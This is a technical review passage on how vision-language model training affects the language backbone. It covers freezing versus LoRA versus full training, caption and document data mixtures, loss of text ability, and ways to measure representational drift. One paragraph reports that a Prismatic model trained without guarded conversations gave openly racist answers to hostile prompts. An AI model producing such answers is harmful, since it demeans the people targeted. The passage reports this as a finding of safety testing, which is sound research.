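In two earlier studies, by contrast, freezing the language model gave better results. In *Zero-Shot Video Question Answering via Frozen Bidirectional Language Models* (2022), updating the language model gave considerably worse zero-shot answers than freezing it. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) reports that when OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained along with the new parts on short captions, its loss fell on both training and held-out captions. But the share of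 correct first choices fell from 12.8 to 6.2 percent on VIST, which involves finding the right picture for a story, and from 14.6 to 1.0 percent on a test of dialogue about images.

The model became better at captions and worse at tasks that require following a longer context. *VILA* trained its language model on interleaved documents instead, which may be why training helped there. When *VILA* used captions alone, the same language model lost much more of its text ability. So whether freezing helps or hurts depends partly on the data the language model would otherwise be trained on.

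### Light adaptation in Idefics2

In their ablations for Idefics2, Laurençon and colleagues compared frozen models with LoRA-adapted ones in both common designs. They connected Mistral 7B to the vision encoder SigLIP, trained each version for 6,000 steps, and averaged four-shot scores on VQAv2, TextVQA, OKVQA and COCO. All but one of the token-insertion versions used a pooling module, which condensed an image's 729 vectors into 64 visual tokens.

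| Design | Pretrained parts | Trainable parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token insertion, no pooling module | Frozen | 5 million | 51.8 |
| Token insertion | Frozen | 740 million | 60.3 |
| Cross-attention | Frozen | 2.3 billion | 66.7 |
| Cross-attention | LoRA | 2.5 billion | 67.3 |
| Token insertion | LoRA | 950 million | 69.5 |

When the language model is frozen, the score rises with the number of trainable parameters. LoRA added only about 210 million parameters to the token-insertion model but raised its score by 9.2 points, enough to pass a cross-attention model with more than twice as many trainable parameters. Changing the pretrained weights evidently mattered more here than the number of new ones. The cross-attention model gained just 0.6 points from LoRA, perhaps because its new layers already served much of the same purpose.

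Token insertion gains 9.2 points based on the reported scores, which rise from 60.3 to 69.5. The paper's text gives the gain as 12.9 points, but no two rows of scores differ by that amount. The preprint and the NeurIPS version both contain this discrepancy. The text is also imprecise about cross-attention's lead among the frozen versions, which it gives as 7 points although the scores differ by 6.4.

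Part of the 9.2 points may not come from the language model. According to the preprint's appendix, LoRA was applied to the language model in the token-insertion design, but a later paper by Laurençon and colleagues describes about 200 million added parameters spread over both the language model and the vision encoder. The two designs were also trained on different amounts of data, because an image takes up 64 positions in one and a single position in the other. The token-insertion design still scored higher when Laurençon and colleagues plotted scores against the number of images or text tokens used in training.

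The comparison has no fully trained version because training still diverged at much lower learning rates. It also has no text-only scores, as the later paper points out, so it shows that light adaptation helps with images but not how it affects the model's language ability.

### What low rank limits

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, by

W′ = W + (α/r) AB

where A has m rows and r columns, B has r rows and n columns, and α is a constant that scales the update. W stays fixed and only A and B learn. As *LangVision-LoRA-NAS* (2025) explains, this reduces the number of trainable values from m × n to m × r + r × n. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. With r = 16, A and B together have 4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many.

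The percentage of parameters trained is a poor guide to how much the model changes, because AB is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and adding it to W will usually alter every entry in W.

The rank r limits the form of the change. For an input x, the update adds A(Bx), multiplied by the scaling constant, to the output. B reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and A expands those 16 into a change in the output. The update can therefore respond to only 16 independent directions in the input and change the output along only 16. For inputs at right angles to those 16 input directions, the layer's output is the same as before the update.

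Nothing in the formula restricts the size of the change along those directions. Suppose v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the color yellow, and training produces the rank-one update −(Wv)vᵀ. Then

W′v = Wv − (Wv)(vᵀv) = Wv − Wv = 0

After a rank-one update, the lowest rank possible, the matrix no longer responds to yellow. It would miss the color in a sentence about a yellow shirt just as it would in a picture of one. Builders usually apply LoRA in many layers, and each layer's changes alter the input to the next, so low-rank updates can still change the activations in complex ways.

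If LoRA's added matrices A and B are kept separate from the original weights W, removing them restores the original language model exactly, which helps anyone who wants to study or protect it. A builder could also apply A and B only to prompts with images, so that text-only prompts run on the original model, as they do with freezing. Merging A and B into W removes both options unless someone keeps a copy of the original W.

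How LoRA compares with full training depends on the rank and on which matrices are updated. In *Explore How to Inject Beneficial Noise in MLLMs* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 7B averaged 61.6 on three benchmarks after instruction tuning with LoRA at rank 128, and 61.4 after full fine-tuning. *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025) reports weak results from applying LoRA at rank 8 to only the query and key matrices of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The paper's explanation is that learning to use images changes a language model too much for so few trainable weights. This is compatible with the LLaVA result, because the Llama experiment used a sixteenth of the rank and updated fewer matrices.

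### Training every weight

Apple's *MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest large example of full training. Apple pretrained models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters "entirely unfrozen" on 45 percent interleaved documents, 45 percent captioned images and 10 percent plain text. Pretraining took 200,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or about 400 billion tokens in total. Apple also kept both the language model and the vision encoder unfrozen during instruction tuning on about 1.45 million examples.

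Training was stable, in contrast to the Idefics2 experiments. McKinzie and colleagues searched for the best peak learning rate η on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and fitted a formula to extrapolate to larger ones:

η = exp(−0.4214 ln N − 0.5535)

N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. The formula gives a learning rate of 0.000022 for 30 billion parameters and about 0.00004 for 7 billion. In *eP-ALM* (2023), researchers could unfreeze the pretrained models without serious damage only at a learning rate of 0.0000001, a hundredth of the connector's. This difference suggests that instability comes from particular training recipes rather than from unfreezing itself.

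*VILA*'s claim that in-context learning requires an unfrozen language model is too broad, because Flamingo improved with worked examples even though its language model was frozen. On COCO, its 9-billion-parameter version rose from 79.4 zero-shot to 99.0 with eight examples. The "zero-shot" prompt contained two examples without images, which may have raised the starting score. MM1's 7-billion-parameter version gained more, going from 76.3 with no examples to 116.3 with eight. *VILA*'s claim may still apply when a small projector is the only other part being trained.

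In-context learning may not require full training either. Laurençon and colleagues compare the base version of Idefics2, which was trained with LoRA, with MM1's fully trained 7-billion-parameter model on four tests with eight worked examples. Idefics2 scored 70.3 against MM1's 63.6 on VQAv2, 57.9 against 46.3 on TextVQA, 54.6 against 51.4 on OKVQA, and 116.0 against 116.3 on COCO. The two also differ in their language models, encoders and data, so the scores don't establish whether LoRA or full training is better, but they do show that a lightly adapted model can match a fully trained one.

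MM1 is less useful for measuring what full training changes. It has no frozen version, and Apple did not release the language models it pretrained for MM1, so outside researchers have no base model to compare with.

### Text-only scores

Unlike freezing, full training can change a language model's text scores, in either direction. *NVLM* compares two VLMs that started from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which averaged 79.8 on four tests of knowledge, math and coding. After multimodal training, LLaVA-OneVision 72B averaged 73.5 and NVIDIA's token-insertion model averaged 84.1. The NVIDIA team credits the improvement to high-quality text data and a large amount of math in the training mixture.

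The language model can change even when scores of this kind rise. NVIDIA's cross-attention model averaged 82.3, 2.5 points above its base model, but its language backbone had drifted as it learned more math. The gain came entirely from MATH, a test of competition problems, where the score rose from 59.7 to 70.6. The other three scores moved by less than a point each, two of them downward. A frozen version would have kept the base model's average of 79.8.

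Averages can also hide losses in particular skills. In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) extracted the language backbones from six released VLMs, all of which had updated language models, and tested them on text alone. Every backbone did worse than its text-only reference model on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions about length, wording or format. The drop was 1.8 points for InternVL3.5, 5.4 for Qwen3-VL, 9.6 for Qwen2.5-VL and 18.7 for Molmo2-O. Scores on knowledge tests held up much better.

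Some of these losses could come from further training of any kind. To check, Choi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL with a text-only model that Qwen's developers had also derived from the Qwen2.5 family. Relative to the same reference model, the text-only model lost nothing on IFEval and gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 14.3 points on GSM8K. This suggests that training on images caused much of the loss, although the two models' training differed in other ways, and the reference model may not be the exact starting point of either.

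There is little evidence on whether LoRA would prevent such losses. Choi and colleagues list both freezing and LoRA as partial remedies but tested neither. *Mellow* (2025) compared LoRA with full training in a small model that takes audio instead of images as input. Full training gave better results on most audio tasks, but only the LoRA version could still answer questions such as who the president of the United States is. Mellow's language model had only 135 million parameters, and a larger one might not lose knowledge so easily.

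*Omni-Embed-Mini* is the closest recent comparison of frozen and lightly adapted models that includes text scores, although its models produce vectors for search, not answers. At 0.9 billion parameters, adding LoRA to the language backbone improved results for every kind of media but worsened them for text. At 2.3 billion, it worsened results for every kind of input, especially speech and audio. Because text didn't improve at either size, the developers kept the backbone frozen. None of these studies trains the same generative VLM on the same data with its language model frozen, adapted with LoRA and fully trained, then tests all three versions on text, so how much LoRA protects text performance in VLMs remains unknown.

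## How does the mix of captions, interleaved documents and plain text affect language ability?

Once developers unfreeze a language model, the text they train it on can change how it handles language, even if they only want to teach it about images. Captions, illustrated web pages and plain prose give it very different training in language.

### Captions and documents as training text

*VILA* uses two image sources that differ in how much text accompanies each image. COYO pairs single images with alt text from web pages, which averages about 23 tokens. MMC4's interleaved documents have about 123 text tokens per image, or roughly 490 in an average document of four images.

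The text in MMC4 is ordinary training material for language models. In *Multimodal C4*, Zhu, Hessel and colleagues (2023) started with C4, a filtered collection of English web pages that developers had already used to train many language models. They downloaded the images from the original pages and used CLIP to score how well each image matched each sentence. They then assigned images to sentences to maximize the total score, generally with at most one image per sentence. In a sample they checked by hand, 80 percent of the images fitted the sentence beside them.

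The training loss for a mixture is a weighted sum:

L(θ) = w_cap L_cap(θ) + w_int L_int(θ) + w_txt L_txt(θ)

Each L is the average next-token loss on captions, interleaved documents or plain text, and each w is the share of text tokens that come from that kind of data. If builders train on captions alone, only the first term remains, so the loss doesn't penalize an update for making the model worse at prose.

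A caption for the ironing picture might be "man in yellow shirt ironing on a car". In a long article, the model may have to repeat a name from several hundred tokens earlier. Captions never require this, so damage to the attention heads that copy earlier names would not raise L_cap. Training on captions also teaches the model to expect text to stop after a phrase. These effects could plausibly explain why captions might harm language ability, but the mixture studies measured scores and did not trace drops to particular heads.

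### How much damage captions do

*VILA* trained Llama 2 7B on 25 million images from each source, then applied the same visual instruction tuning. It tested the language model on MMLU, a text-only exam with four-option questions in 57 subjects. The table also gives the average scores on *VILA*'s four image tests. All scores are percentages.

| Multimodal pretraining data | MMLU | Image tests, zero-shot | Image tests, four-shot |
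|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 46.0 | – | – |
| COYO captions | 28.8 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| MMC4 cut into image-text pairs | 32.4 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| MMC4 documents | 40.7 | 68.7 | 70.9 |
| MMC4 documents and COYO captions | 40.2 | 69.0 | 71.3 |

Guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU, so training on captions removed about four-fifths of Llama 2's margin over chance, while training on interleaved documents removed about a quarter. The amount of text cannot explain this difference, because the model lost less from the dataset with more text. For 25 million images, the interleaved documents in MMC4 had about 3.1 billion text tokens, and the captions in COYO had 0.6 billion.

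Some of the loss may come from instruction tuning, which included no plain text in these runs. *VILA* reports no MMLU score for a model that skipped multimodal pretraining, so the 5.3-point drop with MMC4 is an upper limit on the loss from the documents only if the later tuning didn't raise the score. The differences between rows are better evidence of the pretraining data's effect, because every row used the same tuning.

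The version of MMC4 cut into image-text pairs kept the sentences but removed the surrounding document. It scored only 3.6 points higher on MMLU than the caption version, and lower on image tasks. *VILA* concludes that the interleaved structure matters and the text distribution does not. For language ability, the experiment can't separate those two explanations, because cutting up a document both separates the images and breaks the prose into short pieces.

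Another of *VILA*'s experiments came closer to separating them. It put two images first, followed by the two passages they belonged with. This lowered the zero-shot average by 4.4 percent and the four-shot average by 37.5 percent, which shows that the order matters for learning from examples. *VILA* reports only image scores for this version, though an MMLU score would have helped show whether continuous prose is enough to protect language ability.

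Later work also points to the caption text as the problem. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compared a model pretrained on 520 billion text tokens with models pretrained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video barely affected perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and slightly improved it on web text. Learning from visual data therefore need not harm language much. Adding image-caption pairs gave the worst perplexity of any mixture. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every mixture did worse than the text-only baseline. The mixed-data models were trained on images or video from the start, so the experiment does not measure forgetting in a language model that has already been trained.

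Captions also ranked last in the estimates by Liew and colleagues of how much each kind of token contributes to learning ordinary text.

### Why Apple changed its mixture

McKinzie and colleagues tested data mixtures for MM1 with a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and 200,000 training steps. They scored each model before instruction tuning, using eight captioning and question-answering tests. They also averaged scores on eight text-only tests, including science questions, commonsense reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage.

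Increasing the share of captions relative to interleaved documents raised the zero-shot average from 25.8 to 39.3 percent. Few-shot scores depended on interleaved documents. When these made up at least half the data, the eight-shot average stayed above 61 percent and the four-shot average above 58 percent. Below half, the eight-shot average fell as low as 45 percent and the four-shot average as low as 43.7 percent. Interleaved documents also helped on the text-only tests, probably because they contain long passages.

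Much of this depends on how closely the training data resemble the test. Three of the eight image tests ask for captions, which favors a model trained on captions. McKinzie and colleagues think zero-shot scores mostly reflect how well the mixture matches the test format. Few-shot prompts look more like interleaved documents.

Adding plain text to captions improved both few-shot and text-only scores. Adding it to interleaved documents improved text-only scores but slightly lowered few-shot ones. Apple chose its 45:45:10 mixture of captions, interleaved documents and plain text because it gave strong image scores and kept text-only performance comparable. The smaller differences may be partly noise. McKinzie and colleagues found in early experiments that changing the random order of the data could noticeably affect the model, and models with different mixtures cannot be trained on the same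 examples in the same order.

The 45:45:10 ratio counts training sequences, so it is misleading about how much text each source supplies. Each sequence holds up to 4,096 tokens and 16 images. If captions average 23 tokens, as in COYO, a full sequence of 16 captions has about 370 text tokens. Apple's interleaved documents have about 500 text tokens per image, and MM1 turns each image into 144 visual tokens, so an interleaved sequence would have roughly 3,200 text tokens. A plain-text sequence has 4,096. On these figures, captions supply about 8 percent of MM1's text tokens, interleaved documents about 71 percent, and plain text about 20 percent.

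In Apple's next version, *MM1.5*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) changed the ratio to 50 percent captions, 10 percent interleaved documents and 40 percent plain text. They judged mixtures for a 3-billion-parameter model after instruction tuning instead of before it. Compared with the old ratio, the new one raised average scores by 0.85 points on tests with text in the images, 0.99 points on knowledge tests and about 1.4 points on tests that involve locating objects. The average on tests with several images fell by only 0.05 points.

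Zhang and colleagues suspect that gains on few-shot tests before instruction tuning do not carry over well to the finished model. This partly revises MM1, which reported that its findings about pretraining data still held after instruction tuning. Interleaved documents may also have mattered less in MM1.5 because one-tenth of its instruction data consisted of examples with several images, which could teach some of the same skills.

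The change was smaller than it looks if the aim is to preserve prose. By the same rough arithmetic, captions still supply less than a tenth of the text tokens in the new mixture, and the total amount of long-form text is about the same, though most of it no longer has pictures in it.

The quality of the plain text matters too. Before changing the ratio, Zhang and colleagues replaced the plain text with a better collection covering general knowledge, math and code, which raised the average score on knowledge tests by 0.85 points. All of these tests use images, so they measure language ability only indirectly. The knowledge tests come closest to measuring it, since models can answer many of their questions without seeing the image.

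### Adding images before the language model is finished

Developers usually add images to a finished language model, but they could add them earlier. Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?* using DCLM-1B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 4.3 trillion text tokens. They took copies of the model from different points in that training and trained each on another 28 billion tokens, 90 percent plain text and 10 percent captions, followed by four passes through LLaVA's instruction data.

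Adding images worked best when it started from the checkpoint 80 percent of the way through text training. The resulting model scored 2 percent higher on average over six tasks than one that started from the finished text model, even though it had seen about 860 billion fewer text tokens. Scores rose steadily up to the 80 percent point, so adding images very early did not help.

The 80 and 100 percent copies also differed in how their learning rates were handled. Developers lower this rate toward the end of training, so the 80 percent copy could continue on its original schedule, but the finished model's rate had fallen so low that Keh and colleagues raised it again before adding images. They interpret the result as evidence that continuing training is better than restarting it. The 80 percent copy's advantage may therefore come from avoiding a sudden rise in the learning rate, not from adding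 images earlier. Raising the rate in the same way for the 80 percent copy would test this.

Keh and colleagues also varied the share of captions after the 80 percent point. More captions improved image scores but lowered text scores, although a small share slightly improved text scores compared with none. One percent was too little to help with images, and training on captions alone sharply lowered both scores. They recommend that 10 to 20 percent of tokens be visual at this size. When they trained a model from scratch for only 28 billion tokens, adding captions lowered both scores, perhaps because the model had not yet learned enough language.

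These experiments used captions but no interleaved documents, so they do not show how much plain text a builder needs alongside interleaved documents. The run with no captions is a useful control for studying drift because it started from the same 80 percent copy as the runs with captions and had the same amount of further training. Comparing it with one of those runs before instruction tuning would show which internal changes came from image data and which came from further training of any kind.

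### Text shares in other recipes

The table gives the data percentages that developers chose for pretraining. MM1 counts sequences, Idefics2 counts examples, and Keh and colleagues count tokens, so the same percentage can mean different amounts of text.

| Recipe | Captions | Interleaved documents | Plain text | PDF documents | Tested against other ratios? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM1 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | Yes, before instruction tuning |
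| MM1.5 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | Yes, after instruction tuning |
| Idefics2, first stage | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Idefics2, second stage | 35 | 45 | 0 | 20 | No |
| Keh and colleagues | 10–20 | 0 | 80–90 | 0 | Yes, after instruction tuning |

Laurençon and colleagues used no plain text in Idefics2's pretraining. They relied on interleaved documents from OBELICS, citing its creators' finding that long documents preserve the language model's performance. In tests of individual ingredients, replacing alternative text with model-written captions raised the average image score from 49.8 to 52.9, and adding scanned documents raised the DocVQA score from 42.9 to 49.9. But they don't compare different proportions or report text-only scores from before and after training, so their results show that the mixture works for images but not whether it protects language ability.

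Other builders have used much more plain text. Keh and colleagues note that DeepSeek-VL, a VLM from 2024, used a fixed share of 70 percent. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on extending an open language model to images, cites forgetting during joint training as the reason for keeping at least that much text. It also says the developers of Kimi, a Chinese model family, found that text performance dropped at once when they introduced visual data to a text-trained model, then recovered gradually. The size of a reported loss may therefore depend on how long the builders trained before measuring it.

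A vision-language model can lose language skills even when its training mixture includes plain text. Qwen3-VL's mixture included it, yet Choi and colleagues found that the language backbone did worse than its reference model at following exact instructions. To explain that loss, a builder would need to know which text was in the mixture and how much.

Mixture percentages are also hard to transfer from one recipe to another. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that several well-known mixture studies each use only one training recipe and judge data by an aggregate score.

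### Restoring text scores with instruction data

Builders can also add plain text during instruction tuning. *VILA* mixed in one million text-only examples from FLAN, a collection of language tasks with instructions. The MMLU score of the version pretrained on MMC4 rose from 40.7 to 51.4 percent. The version pretrained on both MMC4 and COYO scored 50.9 percent.

These scores should be compared with the 51.2 percent that Llama 2 scored after tuning on the same text without any images. One image-trained version scored 0.2 points higher and the other 0.3 points lower. The original Llama 2's 46.0 percent is the wrong baseline because tuning on FLAN also trains a model to answer questions.

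The final *VILA* models show how much the baseline can matter. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and DROP tests reading comprehension that involves steps such as counting or addition.

| Size | Model | MMLU | BBH | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original Llama 2 | 46.0 | 32.0 | 31.7 |
| 7B | Llama 2 with text instruction tuning | 51.8 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| 7B | *VILA* | 50.8 | 38.5 | 52.7 |
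| 13B | Original Llama 2 | 55.7 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| 13B | Llama 2 with text instruction tuning | 54.3 | 43.2 | 59.2 |
| 13B | *VILA* | 56.0 | 44.2 | 63.6 |

On DROP, the smaller *VILA* model seems to score 21 points higher than the original Llama 2, but it scores 0.4 points lower than the text-tuned model. It also does slightly worse on the other two tests, while the larger model does better on all three. *VILA* suggests that smaller models' language ability may decline more during multimodal pretraining.

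Text examples can also improve performance on image tasks. Adding FLAN raised *VILA*'s average image scores by 1.2 to 3.3 points, perhaps because it made the model better at following instructions. The gain was larger for the version that had also been trained on captions.

This benefit did not appear in two other studies. Karamcheti and colleagues removed the 40,000 text-only conversations from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Zhang and colleagues varied the text share of MM1.5's instruction data from 0 to 20 percent and found only minor effects on image tests. *VILA* used far more text-only examples than LLaVA-1.5. Its language model had also lost some ability during multimodal pretraining, which Karamcheti and colleagues' Prismatic models skipped, so the text probably had more lost ability to restore.

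The Prismatic test does not show that a builder can safely drop the conversations. All twelve of its benchmarks use images, so they could miss a loss of language ability. The conversations were also the only training data that included offensive requests with guarded replies from ChatGPT. When Karamcheti and colleagues tried hostile prompts, a model built on the original Llama 2 and trained without the conversations gave openly racist answers. Including the conversations produced at least minimal safeguards. The researchers describe this testing as cursory, but it revealed a change in behavior that their benchmark average did not show.

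Longer instruction tuning can further weaken language ability. Keh and colleagues found that image scores improved for up to four passes through the data while text scores declined, and they judged two passes a good compromise. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) also reports that Llama 3 and Mistral lost accuracy on most text tests after visual instruction tuning, especially on the math problems in GSM8K and the science questions in ARC-Challenge.

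### Hidden or forgotten?

*VILA* interprets its recovered MMLU scores as showing that the language abilities were temporarily "hidden" and not "forgotten". The amount of data supports this, since a million instruction examples are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a language model and could hardly have retaught 57 subjects from scratch. Text tuning improved the original Llama 2 by 5.2 points but was associated with a 10.7-point improvement in the image-trained version, so it seems to have undone a loss as well as teaching the usual skills.

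*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) provides similar evidence from image tasks. It trained VLMs on a series of specialized tasks, including identifying birds, counting objects and reading clocks. Some models appeared to forget general skills after the counting task, then partly recovered them while learning the next task. The paper suggests that a narrow task can bias a model toward a particular answer format, which lowers its scores on other tests without erasing the underlying skill.

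*VILA* reports recovery only from fairly mild losses, in models that had fallen to about 40 percent on MMLU. It does not report whether the caption-only model, which had fallen to 28.8 percent, could also recover. That would be a harder test of whether the knowledge was still there. Another test would be to give the damaged models a few worked MMLU examples without further training. If their scores rose much more than Llama 2's, trouble accessing the knowledge or an unfamiliar format would explain more of the loss.

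Even a full recovery would not show that the old circuits had returned, since models with equal scores can work differently inside. The two models that scored 51.4 and 51.2 percent could in principle have both been right on as few as 2.6 percent of the questions. The real overlap is surely much higher, but it can't be calculated from the total scores.

Text tuning starts from the image-trained weights and changes them in whatever way lowers the loss on the new examples, whether or not that brings them closer to their original values. The result could be a repaired version of an old circuit, a new circuit that does the same job, or an old circuit that had always worked but needed a different instruction to produce the answer.

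*Locate-then-Merge* found that putting the original language model's weights back into the tuned VLMs caused large drops on image tests. A recovered VLM that still handles images well is therefore unlikely to have returned to all its original weights, although some of its text circuits may have survived.

Stable scores can also hide changes that matter later. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and Vanschoren (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, used LoRA to adapt Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both interprets and generates images. One round of training taught it enough Welsh to cut its perplexity on unseen Welsh text by 76 percent, while changing its weights by less than 2 percent. Four public benchmarks showed no loss in untrained abilities. But after three rounds in a row, its perplexity on general text was 10 to 100 times that of the original model, on the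 same measures that had held steady after the first round.

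## How can change inside the language model be measured?

Researchers compare weights and activations directly to measure how far a language backbone has drifted from its base model, because benchmark scores can't show this. But "drift" can mean three different things, and a measure of one may be useless for another.

To test whether the language model has changed on text, a researcher might give the original and trained versions the same sentence about a yellow shirt. A researcher might also ask how the model handles images, such as the picture of the man ironing. The base model never received any pictures, so there is no earlier behavior to compare with, but a researcher could feed the VLM's visual tokens to the original weights to see what training the language model added. A third question is whether a tool built on the old model, such as a steering vector for yellow, still works.

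Measuring how much the language model changed may not show whether tools built for the base model still work. If the language model is frozen, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the base model works exactly as before on text but may fail on visual tokens, because its training data included none. A fully trained backbone may have changed a lot on text, yet a steering vector from the base model can still work if training preserved the one direction it relies on.

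### Distance between weights

The coarsest measure compares the weights θ of the base model with the weights θ′ of the backbone:

relative distance = ‖θ′ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. It needs no input text, and a distance of zero guarantees that nothing has changed on text. Any other value is hard to interpret.

Training can change a model's weights only slightly and still have a large effect. The rank-one LoRA update described earlier, which removes the response of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W to the direction v for yellow, has size ‖Wv‖. If W responds about equally to every direction, that is 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the size of W, so a change of about 1.6 percent can remove the response to yellow completely. In the model that Colasurdo and colleagues taught Welsh, a small change in weights also had a large effect.

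Two models' weights or activations can also be far apart even when the models compute nearly the same thing. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that multiplying a layer's activations X by an invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights W by its inverse, leaves the result unchanged, since (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW. For example, one hidden unit's activation could double while the weights applied to it halve. This is less of a problem when comparing a VLM with its base model than when comparing two networks trained separately, because the VLM's training starts from the base model's weights and there is no particular reason for it to rearrange them.

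### Angles between hidden states

The next measure compares what the two models compute on the same text. At each layer, let hₜ be the base model's residual stream at token t and h′ₜ the backbone's. Then

cos(hₜ, h′ₜ) = (hₜ · h′ₜ) / (‖hₜ‖ ‖h′ₜ‖)

distance = 1 − (1/T) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h′ₜ)

where T is the number of tokens. Both models must read identical tokens, because if each writes its own answer, the comparison mixes changes in the model with changes in the text.

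Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions. The first is a large component that every token shares, the second stands for yellow and the third for red. At one word, the base model has h = (3, 1, 0) and the backbone has h′ = (3, 0, 1). Both vectors have length √10, so

cos(h, h′) = (3 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 9/10 = 0.9

which is an angle of about 26 degrees. A cosine of 0.9 sounds close to identical, but the difference between the vectors is 45 percent as long as h itself, and yellow has turned into red. The cosine stays high because the shared component dominates both vectors.

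Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found the same pattern in a real model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, after fine-tuning it on 2,000 text examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For held-out examples, the table gives the average cosine between old and new hidden states, then the average cosine between the lists of feature strengths that the original model's SAE computed from those states.

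| Layer (of 26) | Hidden states | SAE feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The hidden states seem almost unchanged at layer 22, but the features active in them are quite different. The second column may exaggerate the change. This type of SAE sets a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a slight shift can switch it off. The SAE may also work less well on activations from a model it was not trained on.

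In *LaVi*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran text-only MMLU questions through several VLMs built on the same Qwen2 language model and measured the layer-wise distance for each. The design with the smallest distances also kept more of its text ability than the others, so the measure can be informative, though crude. It is still hard to say what counts as a large distance, but a control like the caption-free run by Keh and colleagues would provide a reference point.

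### Similarity between whole sets of activations

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between tokens instead of the tokens' individual vectors. Let X hold the base model's activations, with one row per token and one column per dimension, and let Y hold the backbone's activations for the same tokens. After subtracting each column's mean, Kornblith and colleagues define linear CKA as

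CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes centered kernel alignment (CKA) as the cosine of the angle between two centered tables, each listing how similar every pair of inputs is. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotations and uniform changes of scale, which makes sense for networks that started from different random weights. But rotations matter when reusing tools built for the base model. Suppose training swapped the second and third dimensions in the small example, so that the backbone represents yellow where the base model represented red, and red where it represented yellow. CKA would stay at exactly 1 because the relations between tokens are the same, but the base model's steering vector for yellow would push the backbone toward red.

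CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a single point far enough from the others makes CKA drop sharply. This matters in practice for language models because their activations are often far larger at the first token than elsewhere.

CKA can also stay high when activations have lost usable information. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing low-variance directions from the activations barely affected CKA but made information much harder to extract. A rarely used feature, such as one for a single spatial relation, may account for very little variance, so losing it could easily leave CKA almost unchanged.

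*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that values of the similarity score CKA have no intuitive meaning, so a CKA of 0.9 does not mean that two models are 90 percent the same. It studies stitching as an alternative, which feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers and checks how well the combination performs. No other similarity score is an obvious replacement for CKA. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a comparison in which no measure was consistently best at tracking changes in behavior.

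### Reconstruction by the old SAE

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is more directly useful to someone who wants to reuse an SAE. For activations hᵢ with mean h̄ and reconstructions ĥᵢ,

FVU = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

Suppose the base model's SAE has features for the shared component and for yellow, but none for red. The backbone's activations at two words are (3, 0, 1) and (3, 3, 0). The SAE reconstructs the first as (3, 0, 0) and the second perfectly, so the total squared error is 1. The mean activation is (3, 1.5, 0.5). The squared distance from each activation to the mean is 2.5, for a total of 5. The FVU is therefore 1/5, or 0.2.

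If the SAE did have a feature for red, the FVU would be zero, even though the model now represents red at a word where it used to represent yellow. A low FVU shows that the old SAE can describe the new activations, but not that the model uses the same features for the same text. Testing that requires comparing feature strengths, as Chopra did.

No SAE perfectly reconstructs even the model it was trained on, so the FVU on the base model has to serve as the baseline. It also matters whether researchers retrained the SAE first. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean FVU of only 0.005 at text positions in a VLM called LLaVA-MORE, but the SAEs had been trained further on the VLM's activations, so the figure doesn't measure how well the original SAEs fit the VLM.

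### Stage-wise model diffing

Continuing to train an SAE can itself reveal what changed. If researchers trained a new SAE from scratch on the backbone, its features would come out in a different order, and feature 812 in one dictionary would have no connection with feature 812 in the other. Stage-wise model diffing starts from the base model's SAE instead and trains it further on the new model's activations. Features then tend to keep their places in the list, and researchers can compare each feature's old decoder direction d_f with its new one d′_f:

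c_f = cos(d_f, d′_f)

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) combines this cosine with a comparison of the inputs that activate a feature before and after training. If the cosine is high and the inputs are similar, training has preserved the feature. A feature with a low cosine may have rotated but kept its role if the inputs are similar, or taken on a new role if they differ.

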